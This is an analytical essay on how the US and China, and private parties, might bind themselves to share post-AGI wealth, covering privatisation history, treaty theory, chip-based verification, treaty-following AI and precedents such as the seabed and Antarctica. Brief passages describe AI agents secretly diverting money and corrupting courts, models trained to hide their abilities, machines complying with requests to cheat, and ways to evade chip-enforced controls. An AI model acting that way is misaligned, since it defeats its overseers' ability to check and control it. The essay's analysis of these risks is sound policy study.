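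*From Soviets to oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2018) provides the best scholarly support for Moorhouse's account. Prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, wiping out household savings, and people found it very hard to value the vouchers. Novokmet and his co-authors think it plausible that small groups bought large quantities of them cheaply in the chaos. They estimate that the richest 1%'s share of national income rose from less than 6% in 1989 to about 16% in 1996. But they caution that unequal wages probably also played an important part, and that their data can't separate the causes.

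Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, puts more weight on the Soviet-era managers who already ran the companies. They used voucher auctions and sales to workers to secure their own control. The government gave away almost 60% of the gas company Gazprom for vouchers, much of it to the company's managers and employees.

Russians who kept their vouchers also often did badly. About 500 investment funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers, according to Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, but their share of the privatised companies was only about a quarter as large. Supyan, in *Privatization in Russia*, blames the lack of any effective mechanism for using the vouchers. Teaching people about the stock market would not have solved that problem.

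Some sales were reasonable. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) found the very low value of Russian companies puzzling. Treisman argues that the low prices of company stakes sold in 1995 and 1996 reflected real dangers, including the chance that the Communists would win the next election and cancel the sales. Foreign investors mostly stayed away. By Treisman's figures, $150 million spread across Russian shares in November 1995 would have grown to $5.2 billion by May 2008, but a family that needed food in 1993 could hardly have waited fifteen years to see whether shares would rise.

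The Czech Republic also gave its citizens a windfall through privatisation, in 1992. In *Test of Permanent Income Hypothesis on Czech Voucher Privatization*, Hanousek and Tuma found from a survey that people spent only a small part of it. So people don't always rush to cash in an unfamiliar claim. The Russian case is mainly a warning about letting poor people sell new claims for cash before honest institutions exist to manage them. It is less relevant to a deal like Bob's, which gives him more wealth when he is poorest.

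### What the law would enforce

Whether courts will enforce a private deal depends partly on how people come to own the new resources. If governments auction them, the parties can stake wealth they have today. A neutral third party holds the money, and whoever wins the stake uses it to bid in the auction. Moorhouse thinks such deals would be much like ordinary contracts.

Governments might instead give every citizen an equal share, which Moorhouse calls a "star credit". If these credits made up most of the world's wealth, a bet staked on today's savings would be tiny by comparison. To trade on a larger scale, people would have to promise credits they had not received and might never receive. Moorhouse concludes that common-law courts would not recognise such promises today.

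American law may be a little more permissive. According to USLegal, nobody can assign a mere possibility, but a court may enforce the assignment once the thing exists, if the deal was fair, the buyer gave something in return, and it doesn't offend public policy. *Contract Law's Transferability Bias* argues that the law generally favours letting people transfer their contractual rights. Judges and legislators are warier of letting people sell their future labour. Nolo's *What Is an Assignment of Contract?* notes that many states forbid employees to assign future wages. Chest of Books' *Assignment Of Contract Rights Not Yet Acquired* quotes an old case about wages assigned without any time limit, in which the court said that "a man may not sell himself into slavery". A star credit would not be a wage, so it is hard to predict which reasoning a court would follow.

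Tatis stopped paying in 2024, and an arbitrator ordered him to pay what he owed. Front Office Sports reports that a California judge upheld the award in May 2026 because Tatis had raised his objections under the state's lending law too late. The judge did not decide whether the contract was lawful, and Tatis's lawyers plan to appeal. An AI arbiter would also depend on the courts to collect from a loser who refuses to pay.

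Governments could also ban people from transferring their claims, or manage the resources collectively. That would have stopped Russians from selling their vouchers, but it would also stop Bob from insuring himself. People could then trade only political influence. Most democracies ban selling votes, though American voters can in effect legally swap them, and legislators routinely do. Ava might promise to support Ben's causes if totalism proves false, in return for his support of hers if it proves true. Moorhouse knows of no precedent for a swap that depends on an uncertain outcome, but guesses that it would be legal.

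### Safeguards and what they would block

A test of understanding would keep out people who were confused or acting on impulse. It could show whether Bob knows what he will owe, but not whether he knows how much he will want the money later. It would also exclude some people with good reasons to insure themselves. And it would probably favour the wealthy and well connected, whom Moorhouse expects to understand the value of future claims first.

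A cap limits the damage from bad judgement without anyone having to detect it. If nobody could commit more than 10% of their future claims, even the most careless seller would keep 90%. The cap would reduce sensible traders' gains by different amounts. Annie could promise only 1 of her 10 units in the poor case, so at the same price per unit, Bob's certainty equivalent would rise to 32.5 instead of 35.5. Ava could stake only 5 units, but in a large market these would buy 45, and the good she expects to do would still rise from 545 to about 990.

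The cap wouldn't stop people from selling the permitted share too cheaply. It would have allowed Tatis's deal, for example, because he sold exactly 10%. It also wouldn't stop one buyer from collecting a tenth of everyone's claims, which is why Moorhouse also considers limiting how much anyone can own.

Voiding deals afterwards addresses bad judgement more directly. Courts already release people from contracts because of duress, serious mistakes or grossly unfair terms, but not for poor judgement alone. Moorhouse suggests broader grounds, perhaps with AI helping judges decide whether a deal was unwise given what the parties could have known when they made it. People could also agree in advance to let a future AI model cancel their deal on those grounds, though careless people are the least likely to ask for such a clause.

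Whoever loses from a deal has a reason to claim it was a mistake, and some deals are worth signing despite a higher risk of false claims than others. Annie makes so much from insuring Bob that she would still sign if he had a 70% chance of escaping payment when the total is large. Ben's profit is so small that he would refuse to trade if Ava had even an 8% chance of escaping her payment. A rule that made deals easy to void would therefore block low-profit deals like Ben's before very profitable ones like Annie's, even though a large profit for one side is often a sign that the other has misjudged the price.

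Moorhouse would introduce private deals gradually, starting with the most promising and robust. He considers deals that stake present wealth relatively safe, and deals that commit large shares of future income or political influence much riskier. But if most wealth arrives later as a windfall, the safer deals will cover very little of it. By the time governments are ready to permit the larger deals, people may already know who would have won.

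## Whether an early agreement would hold once one side is ahead

Moorhouse's Forethought model assumes that both countries will keep their agreement. Suppose the US and China agree to take 5,000 units each, and the US then gains a decisive strategic advantage. It could hand over China's half or keep all 10,000 units, and China could not punish it. If both governments expect the winner to break its word, signing is worth 100 units to each, the same as racing without an agreement. If they see a 50% chance that the winner will keep its word, signing is worth about 707 units, and at 90% it is worth about 3,380. The agreement therefore loses much of its value as insurance against losing the race unless both sides are nearly sure that the winner will keep its word.

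### Why the rising side's promise fails

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which an agreement that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. This can happen without deceit, since each government in Fearon's model understands the other's strength and motives perfectly.

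German leaders in 1914, for example, feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but once stronger, it would have pressed its advantage anyway. Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He suggests this may have made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim it caused the war by itself. In his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to invade.

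Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that settlements fail when power shifts far and fast. In his model, two states share a stream of output, and either can go to war at any time. War destroys a fraction d of everything, and the winner takes the rest. If one state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, and both states care enough about the future, they will fight whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d

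The same reasoning can be applied to the US and China, using new numbers and ignoring their dislike of risk. Suppose that 10,000 units are at stake, nearly all of them still to come, and that a war would destroy a fifth of them. The odds are even today, but next year the US will have a 95% chance of winning. Fighting today is worth 4,000 units to each country, so both would prefer an even split. But by next year the US could expect 7,600 from fighting and would accept no less. It can therefore credibly promise China at most 2,400, which is less than the 4,000 China can expect from attacking now. A settlement would have been possible if the US's chance had risen only to 75%.

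If the shift took decades, the US could give China most of the output in the meantime, and China might settle for that. An intelligence explosion would leave little time for such transfers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, concludes there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it.

The formula also shows why very destructive weapons can prevent war. If war would destroy half of everything, no shift in power is large enough to make it worthwhile. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to win without much damage.

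A country can be ahead and still have good reason to keep an agreement. If it tries to seize everything, it gives up its guaranteed half for the all-or-nothing gamble it avoided by signing. As when it signed, that gamble makes sense only if its chance of winning is above about 92% in Moorhouse's model, or about 70% with the farmers' milder risk aversion. Enforcement can therefore work without making cheating impossible, as long as it keeps the leader's confidence below that level.

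### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

Governments have to agree on a treaty's terms before anyone can enforce it. Many scholars had thought that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon (1998) accepts this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, but shows that a long future also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms.

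Suppose a treaty will divide 100 units a year between two governments, and one of them could raise its share from 50 to 55 by refusing to sign for a year, during which it gets nothing. If the treaty lasts five years, that government gives up 50 units to gain 25. If it lasts fifty years, the government gives up the same 50 units to gain 250. If the treaty is permanent, both governments could reason this way and delay signing for a long time.

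Fearon suggests this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the older theory. Even the START treaty on nuclear arms, signed in 1991, took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Since delay does little harm while the odds are near even, the US and China could haggle at first and then find that one of them no longer needed a deal.

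The political scientist Tingley finds that a long future can even make war more likely if one side expects its bargaining strength to grow. The other side would have to live with worse terms for longer, so it has more reason to fight first.

### Growing in step

Moorhouse suggests that the two countries could try to prevent either from gaining a decisive lead. They would grow at rates that roughly kept the agreed balance, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. This works only if each can see what the other has, neither can win by cheating once, and both care enough about the future.

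Suppose that keeping to the agreement brings a country 5 units a year, while cheating brings 8 in the first year and 3 a year once the other side retaliates. Two years of retaliation lose the country 4 units, more than the 3 it gained by cheating. But if cheating permanently defeats the other side, the country gets 10 units every year and nobody is left to retaliate. A country that cares more about the future then has more reason to cheat. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

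Moorhouse takes nuclear arms control as a model. Under the SALT and START treaties, the two superpowers limited their arsenals and checked on each other with satellites and on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited their defences too, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles and had less to gain from cheating. The US and China might similarly agree that each will leave the other some way to disable its AI systems. A country would then need a much larger lead before it could safely break the agreement.

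Advances in AI are probably harder to count than missiles. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a cap on computing power would stop one country from getting ahead by outspending the other, but that better algorithms would still get more out of the same chips. A cap on what AI systems can do would deal with this, but it would need tests that no developer could cheat.

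A leading country might offer something narrower, such as a promise not to develop anything that would undermine its rival's nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would protect the rival for long. A technology that nobody foresaw may defeat the deterrent, and by the time it appears the rival may be too weak to demand new terms. They think countries that are behind may therefore press for a guaranteed balance of power while they still have leverage.

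### AI that binds its own state

A government could make its promises more credible by giving up the power to break them. Moorhouse imagines AI systems that retaliate for any breach, even when retaliation no longer serves the government that built them. They would work like the "Dead Hand" mechanism for nuclear retaliation, but could match their response to the size of the offence. A country could also install systems that would badly damage the country if it broke the agreement. In either case, its rival must be able to check that the systems would work this way, which may be as hard as checking for hidden weapons.

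*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes designing the AI agents that a state uses for its ordinary work so that they obey its instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If these agents ran most of an army and a civil service, a government that wanted to cheat would have few people who could carry out the breach.

The proposal builds on O'Keefe's argument that AI agents which disregard the law would undermine agreements made before AGI. He imagines two AI companies considering whether to split their future profits. One company's agent, told to maximise the value of the company's shares, could secretly earn money and send it straight to the shareholders. Because the money would bypass the company, the other company would have trouble claiming its part. The agent might also corrupt the courts. A company that expects its partner's agent to do these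 things won't sign the agreement.

O'Keefe proposes that the companies agree that all their advanced agents will obey the law and treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check the agents. In a dispute, neither company could use AI that the other lacked, and any ambiguity would be resolved in favor of restricting the agents and their owners. He thinks the agreement could still fail even with these terms.

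Agreements between states also face a problem of deniability. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that outsiders often couldn't tell whether an AI agent had broken a treaty on orders or on its own initiative, and might assume it was following orders. A government that meant to comply would therefore struggle to prove it. An agent without legal restraints might also break treaties more readily than an official would, since it would have no career to lose and would be less likely to leak to the press. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

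According to the article, such agents could make it nearly impossible to revoke promises to share the benefits of AI. But for this to work, the weaker country must be able to verify the stronger country's agents, which will be harder if those agents are much more capable than its own. The stronger country must also be unable to replace them with agents that ignore the treaty.

### A joint enforcer or a joint project

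The US and China could also build an enforcer together instead of binding themselves separately. Moorhouse describes an impartial military force, run by AI systems that are bound to uphold the agreement and strong enough to deter either country from breaking it. A human force of this kind has never been feasible, because the incentive to capture it would be too strong. The two countries might trust an AI force more than a human one if they designed it jointly and could confirm what it was built to do and that nobody could tamper with it. The force would also have to keep up with both countries' technology, or the leading country could eventually become too strong for it to deter.

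Joint development would address the shift in power itself. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers build frontier AI together, so that neither gets it first. Moorhouse compares this to European states merging their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Aarne and Petrie call a shared project "a significant political ask", and the partners would still have to verify that neither was secretly running its own.

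In Fearon's theory, even the leader might accept an agreement, because a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength if that saves it from attack. In European balance-of-power politics, for example, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains.

But what one side hands over may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more. AI chips or a copy of a leading model could also help the side that receives them press for more. Powell's analysis suggests that such transfers are most dangerous when a single one greatly changes the odds of winning a war, so many small transfers may be safer than one decisive one.

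### Rules built into AI chips

Chips may be easier to monitor than algorithms or intentions, because training powerful AI takes so many of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could certify, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or other secrets. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the keys it uses to sign these statements and could also destroy the chip.

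States could use the devices on the chips only to verify what others were doing, and retaliate by ordinary means if someone cheated. Alternatively, the chips could enforce rules themselves, perhaps by blocking the training of any model above a certain size until it passed a safety test. A country could then leave the agreement only by breaking into its chips or making new chips without the devices, and either would usually take time.

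Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when such an agreement would hold. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1 to each side. Winning a race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. A race also has a probability c of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, and the first to cheat has a probability q of winning if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

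W(1 − c)q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the limit falls to about 56%. The model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, may make cheating look less tempting than it is. It also keeps the chance of catastrophe fixed, although a side that cheated and had a huge lead could slow down and take more care.

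Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable than rules that the chips enforce. If inspectors catch a cheat quickly, the other side can start racing at once, so cheating first brings little advantage. But if one country secretly gets around the enforced rules, they will still restrict its rival's chips. Enforced rules are safer only if a cheat could win before anyone had time to respond, perhaps within hours, which they didn't think plausible in 2025.

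All this depends on keeping the chips secure. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If a country slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 10,000 they would almost certainly find one. But stealing a powerful model might take only one doctored device, which they would have a 0.1% chance of finding. To guard against hidden flaws in the design, each rival bloc could build its own monitoring processor, and the chip would work only when the two processors agreed. States would also have to track the powerful chips that don't have the device.

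In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the technology would work, but said early versions might have to compromise on security. They wanted research to begin as soon as possible so that it would be ready in time. Nobody had a reliable way to test a model whose developer had trained it to hide its abilities, and a chip often can't detect whether a computation is dangerous, because the danger depends on how people use the result. Work on law-abiding AI agents was also still developing in 2026. That May, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) described them as a "plausibly desirable" form of AI.

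Moorhouse is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would hold a great-power agreement together, but he is more hopeful than not, and he notes that states could combine several. He worries that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange and untested to rely on.

### How AI could enforce a treaty indefinitely

More advanced AI might enforce an agreement for as long as civilisation lasts. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, explains how a dominant power could do this with a constitution. It draws on *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

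1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police AI might obey the constitution, consult the AGI when the text is unclear, and stop anyone from building AI that is disloyal to it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
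4. As the working systems learn and change, it regularly reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Error correction can preserve digital copies exactly for millions of years, far longer than any founder lives.

The original still has to learn about new circumstances before it can judge them, and what it learns might change its values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking several copies, briefing them in different ways and letting them discuss the case. Majority voting would remove most random errors. If each of nine copies had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. But voting wouldn't correct a mistake that all the copies shared, such as one caused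 by a flaw in the original's training.

MacAskill argues that a treaty between two countries could work in much the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. To do that, they would need to understand much better what goes on inside an AI system. He thinks this is possible in principle, and expects that some such treaties would benefit both sides, though not necessarily permanent ones.

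The arrangement could fail in several ways:

- The developers don't know how to give an AGI the intended goal. Finnveden and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved this problem, though they thought that a solution was likely with enough time and effort.
- The working systems' values drift in ways that the checks miss.
- Someone outside the arrangement becomes strong enough to overthrow it. The claim that an institution could last for millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and give it the means to defend itself.
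- One country keeps armed AI systems that its rival never inspects.
- The technology arrives too late. Finnveden and his co-authors don't claim that such stability would be possible as soon as AGI exists.

The last of these is a particular problem for an early deal between the US and China. The agreement would most need enforcing while one country was pulling ahead, which might be before AI could enforce it reliably. Until then, the older methods would have to keep both countries to the agreement.

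If the method did work, it would also preserve the drafters' mistakes. An AGI that checks every decision against the original text will resist a leader who wants to cheat, but also one who has discovered that the text is wrong. Finnveden et al. mention that a very cautious institution could even forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. The enforcer's resistance to change would reassure the weaker country, but it would also make the enforcer dangerous if the terms were bad.

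### Changing the terms by joint consent

Holding the stronger country to an agreement conflicts less with fixing the agreement's mistakes if changes require both countries' consent. Suppose the terms turn out to waste 40% of what the countries divide, leaving each with 3,000 units instead of 5,000. If either country could rewrite the terms alone, the stronger one would take nearly everything. If the terms could never be changed, the waste would be permanent. If both countries have to agree, they can adopt any revision that gives each more than 3,000, and the weaker country can refuse anything that would leave it with less.

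Under the chip proposal, each device would accept new rules only if a set of major states had all signed them cryptographically, so no state alone could loosen its own restrictions or tighten a rival's. An AI enforcer could similarly have the goal of upholding the treaty, including any amendments both parties had signed, but it would have to judge whether those signatures were genuine and freely given.

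Requiring both parties to consent to changes works best for correcting mistakes that hurt them both. If new technology makes one country's share far more valuable than the other's, that country has no reason to renegotiate the division unless it is compensated. Two governments might also leave in place a rule that harms people who have no vote, such as the citizens of other countries or digital minds. And a leader that can't override the treaty may still be able to pressure its rival into consenting by withholding things the treaty doesn't cover, such as new medicines.

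The hardest design question is what happens when the parties can't agree. If the old rules continue, any party that benefits from a mistake in them can preserve it by refusing to sign a change, but if the rules lapse, any party can threaten to end them by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie's chips would shut down unless they were updated regularly, perhaps every three months. A country that had secretly freed its own chips from this requirement could then shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign the next update.

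Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the states extend the existing rules when there is no agreement on new ones. That is difficult with only two parties. If one signature is enough, a country could agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones on some of its chips. If an extension takes both signatures, either country can still withhold its own to extract concessions. Technical safeguards against conflicting signatures might help, but Aarne and Petrie leave their design to further research. Alternatively, chips whose rules have expired could fall back on a limited set of permitted uses instead of shutting down. This would make a refusal to sign less damaging, though they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

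States could instead let a large majority change the rules over one member's objection. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but the majority could use it against a single state, for instance by slowing down the kind of chip that state mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. They add that states might accept majority rule if they were unsure enough who would be outvoted, so this too may be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be ahead.

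## How treaties have handled unknown futures

Governments have signed many treaties without knowing who would gain from them, usually with an end date. *The Continent of International Law* (2016), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, examines 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, where UN members must register their treaties. The typical agreement in the sample has a fixed term, as do over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. A permanent half-and-half treaty between the US and China would therefore be unusual for its duration alone.

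### Why states choose short terms

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains why states might plan to renegotiate an agreement. Two states can both gain from an agreement but don't know how it will divide the gains, and they learn this only once it is in force. They can sign once for two periods, or sign for one period and then renegotiate. Renegotiating takes time and money, and both states dislike risk. The less they know about who will gain, the more a short first term is worth to them. Random noise in the results makes a short first term worth less, because it hides the agreement's own effects.

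An example, with numbers that aren't Koremenos's, shows the size of the two effects. Suppose a treaty produces 100 units a year for two countries and will turn out to split them 80 to 20, but neither country knows which of them it will favour. If both dislike risk as mildly as Moorhouse's two farmers, each values a year under the treaty as much as 45 guaranteed units. If they reopen it after a year and restore an even split, each gets 50 units a year, so reopening is worth 5 units a year to each. If the split would have been 60 to 40, reopening is worth only about half a unit a year to each.

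Suppose recessions and harvests also affect the results, so that the first year's figures identify the favoured country only three times in four. The countries' best option is then to move about 10 units from the apparent winner to the apparent loser, which is worth less than 1 unit to each. If talks cost each side 2 units, the countries should reopen the treaty only when the imbalance is large and the evidence is clear.

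During an intelligence explosion, the US and China would face a lot of both uncertainty and noise. If China's economy doubled in a year, its rivals would struggle to tell how much of the growth came from the treaty and how much from a new algorithm. So the model supports a short first term for a post-AGI agreement less strongly than one might expect.

The model also leaves out the main danger, which is Moorhouse's worry about expiry dates, that the parties' bargaining power will change. According to *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), a blog summary of the paper, the renegotiated terms reflect what the parties have learned, while their bargaining power stays the same.

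Koremenos later tested the idea on data in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), which found that states use fixed terms more when they are more uncertain and more risk-averse, and less when fixed terms are burdensome. A working paper, Koremenos (2009), describes the method and the 145 agreements she had coded by then. One team of coders judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve, and another recorded its provisions, so that neither judgement would influence the other. The coders found serious uncertainty about future conditions behind 80% of the economic agreements and 48% of the environmental ones. Those figures are close to the shares of agreements with fixed terms in the later, larger sample.

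Bargaining power did change among coffee exporters. In 1962, they were trying to agree on quotas to hold up the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries, whose production was growing fast, did not. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that the dispute would have been intractable without a time limit. The exporters signed for a limited period and changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos concludes that a short term can make a promise more credible, because each country has reason to keep it for as long as it lasts.

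Short terms also seem to speed up negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that governments spent twice as long bargaining over agreements without a fixed term. That fits Fearon's argument that parties hold out longer for a good deal when it will bind them for longer.

### When states reopen what they signed

A right to renegotiate is useful only if governments notice that something is wrong. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, studied treaties in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Most of these treaties run for ten years before either side may withdraw, and most let investors take a government to arbitration. Of the 2,043 treaties in their data, which entered into force between 1962 and 2007, governments had renegotiated 177 by 2010.

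Governments were more likely to renegotiate after investors had brought claims against them. The model predicts that about 15% of treaties will be renegotiated within thirty years if the parties face no claims, and about 25% if they have faced at least three in the previous three years. Claims against other countries made no such difference. South Africa, for example, reconsidered its treaties only after European investors challenged its policy of black economic empowerment in mining. The government later admitted in an official review that it had not understood what it was signing in the 1990s.

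As governments learned more, some wanted weaker commitments and others wanted stronger ones. Canada rewrote its standard investment treaty in 2004 to leave more room for social policy, while China began to offer investors stronger protection and binding arbitration as its own companies invested more abroad.

Haftel and Thompson also tested whether shifts in economic strength lead countries to renegotiate. Renegotiation was no more likely when the gap in income per head between the two countries had widened or narrowed a lot since they signed. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that the stronger side will always reopen a treaty, but income gaps change slowly, and no country in the data became able to dominate its partner.

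States have been slow to change their investment agreements, even with more claims and more experience. Thompson, Broude and Haftel (2019), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, count about 300 that states have renegotiated or ended, out of more than 3,000. If governments learn mostly from harm they have suffered themselves, a review clause will do little about a mistake that causes huge harm without causing smaller harms first.

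Learning can also end an agreement that was worth keeping. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2023) models a deal that favours one party, though neither knows which at the start. Either party can leave at any time, and each stays until it is sufficiently convinced that the other is the favoured one. Such agreements generally last too long or end too soon for the parties' combined benefit. Vague terms make them last longer, because the parties find out more slowly who is losing. The paper's example is the World Trade Organization, where the US came to think that rulings on disputes were unfair to it and disabled the dispute system it had helped to create.

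### The deep seabed: detailed rules for an industry that never came

Rocks rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's waters. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared this part of the seabed and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". At the time, many people expected mining to begin within a decade or two, but nobody knew when it would be profitable, what the metals would sell for, or which countries would have the technology.

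The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which 119 delegations signed on its opening day in December 1982, contained detailed commercial terms for seabed mining. It created an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Any company that wanted a site had to propose two of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Mining companies had to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms. A formula based on the world's nickel consumption limited production. Each contractor owed $1 million a year from the start of its contract, even before it mined anything, and under one payment option the Authority could later take 70% of the most profitable portion of a mine's proceeds.

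Article 155 did provide a way to revise all this. The parties would hold a review conference fifteen years after the year commercial production began. If they could not agree within five years, three quarters of them could adopt and ratify amendments that would bind everyone.

The drafters tied the review to the start of commercial production, the event whose timing they were most likely to get wrong. Commercial production has never begun, so the fifteen years would still not have started today.

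Pressure for change came from outside the clause. The US had voted against the Convention and refused to sign it, objecting to the production limits, the technology rules and the possibility of being bound by amendments it hadn't accepted, among other things. Most other industrial countries stayed out too. Metal prices were lower than prospective miners had hoped, and many governments had become friendlier to markets. By November 1993 the Convention had the sixty ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, but nearly all came from developing countries, which lacked the technology and money to run the system.

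The UN Secretary-General began informal talks on the problem in 1990. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a second agreement that overrides the first wherever they conflict. It removed the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology, the $1 million annual fee and the special powers of the review conference. It kept the common heritage principle, the Authority and the reserved sites. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's governing council for whichever country had the largest economy on the day the Convention took effect. That was the US, which would get the seat if it joined, even if another economy had overtaken it by then.

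The twelve-year-old terms were fairly easy to rewrite because no one had yet earned anything under them. The countries that stayed out also had something the others needed. The terms therefore changed partly because of learning and partly because of bargaining power, and the stronger countries got most of what they wanted.

The 1994 negotiators left the detailed mining rules for later, but let any country whose company was ready to mine demand that the rules be finished within two years. Nauru made that demand in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 with no rules adopted. The Authority's council postponed them again in July 2026, Eco-Business reports in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The annual session then ended without a rulebook, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

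Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone knows enough to write the rules. More than 40 governments support a moratorium on deep-sea mining until scientists better understand the environmental risks, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, which opposes mining. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts.

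The US, still not a party, is licensing companies under its own 1980 law. In November 2026 The Metals Company said it expected American regulators to decide by mid-December on its application to explore and mine in international waters (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The Center for Biological Diversity announced that conservation groups had sued in September over the regulators' earlier certification of an exploration application. Two of the company's subsidiaries are also in litigation with the Authority, in the first contentious case to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026).

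The members of the Authority can wait for better information only as long as non-members also wait. If American companies start mining first, the members may learn a lot about the environmental effects, but they will have less left to decide. A moratorium on settling other star systems would have the same weakness if any country able to launch probes stayed outside it.

### Antarctica: postponing the question of ownership

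Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The US and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. Nobody knew what lay under the ice, or whether either superpower would put missiles on the continent.

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961. They banned military bases, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, and gave one another the right to inspect any station. They left open who owned the land. Under Article IV, a country that signs neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new one.

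Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty therefore removes the incentive to race for territory. A government that builds more research stations may learn more about Antarctica, but it does not strengthen its legal claim to the land. Argentina and Britain kept to the treaty even when they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, although people often describe its thirty-year review as one. The voting members can change the treaty at any time if they all agree. Since June 1991, any one of them has also been able to call a review conference, which can adopt amendments by majority. If an amendment then fails to win the ratifications it needs within two years, any country may give two years' notice and leave. No country has ever called such a conference, perhaps partly because a government that wanted one small improvement would risk letting others leave.

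The treaty contained no rule on mining, which seemed remote in 1959. By the 1980s it seemed less so, and the members spent six years writing a convention to regulate it, which they adopted in June 1988. Each claimant country had to ratify the convention before it could take effect. In 1989 two claimants, Australia and France, announced that they would not ratify it and called for full environmental protection instead. In October 1991, just over three years after adopting the convention, the members signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

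The reversal came from a change in public opinion, helped by the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in March 1989, rather than from any great geological discovery. If the mining convention had taken effect quickly and companies had invested under it, governments would have found the ban much harder to adopt. This is a fairly clear case of delay helping because people's values changed, and supporters of waiting hope for the same kind of improvement after AGI.

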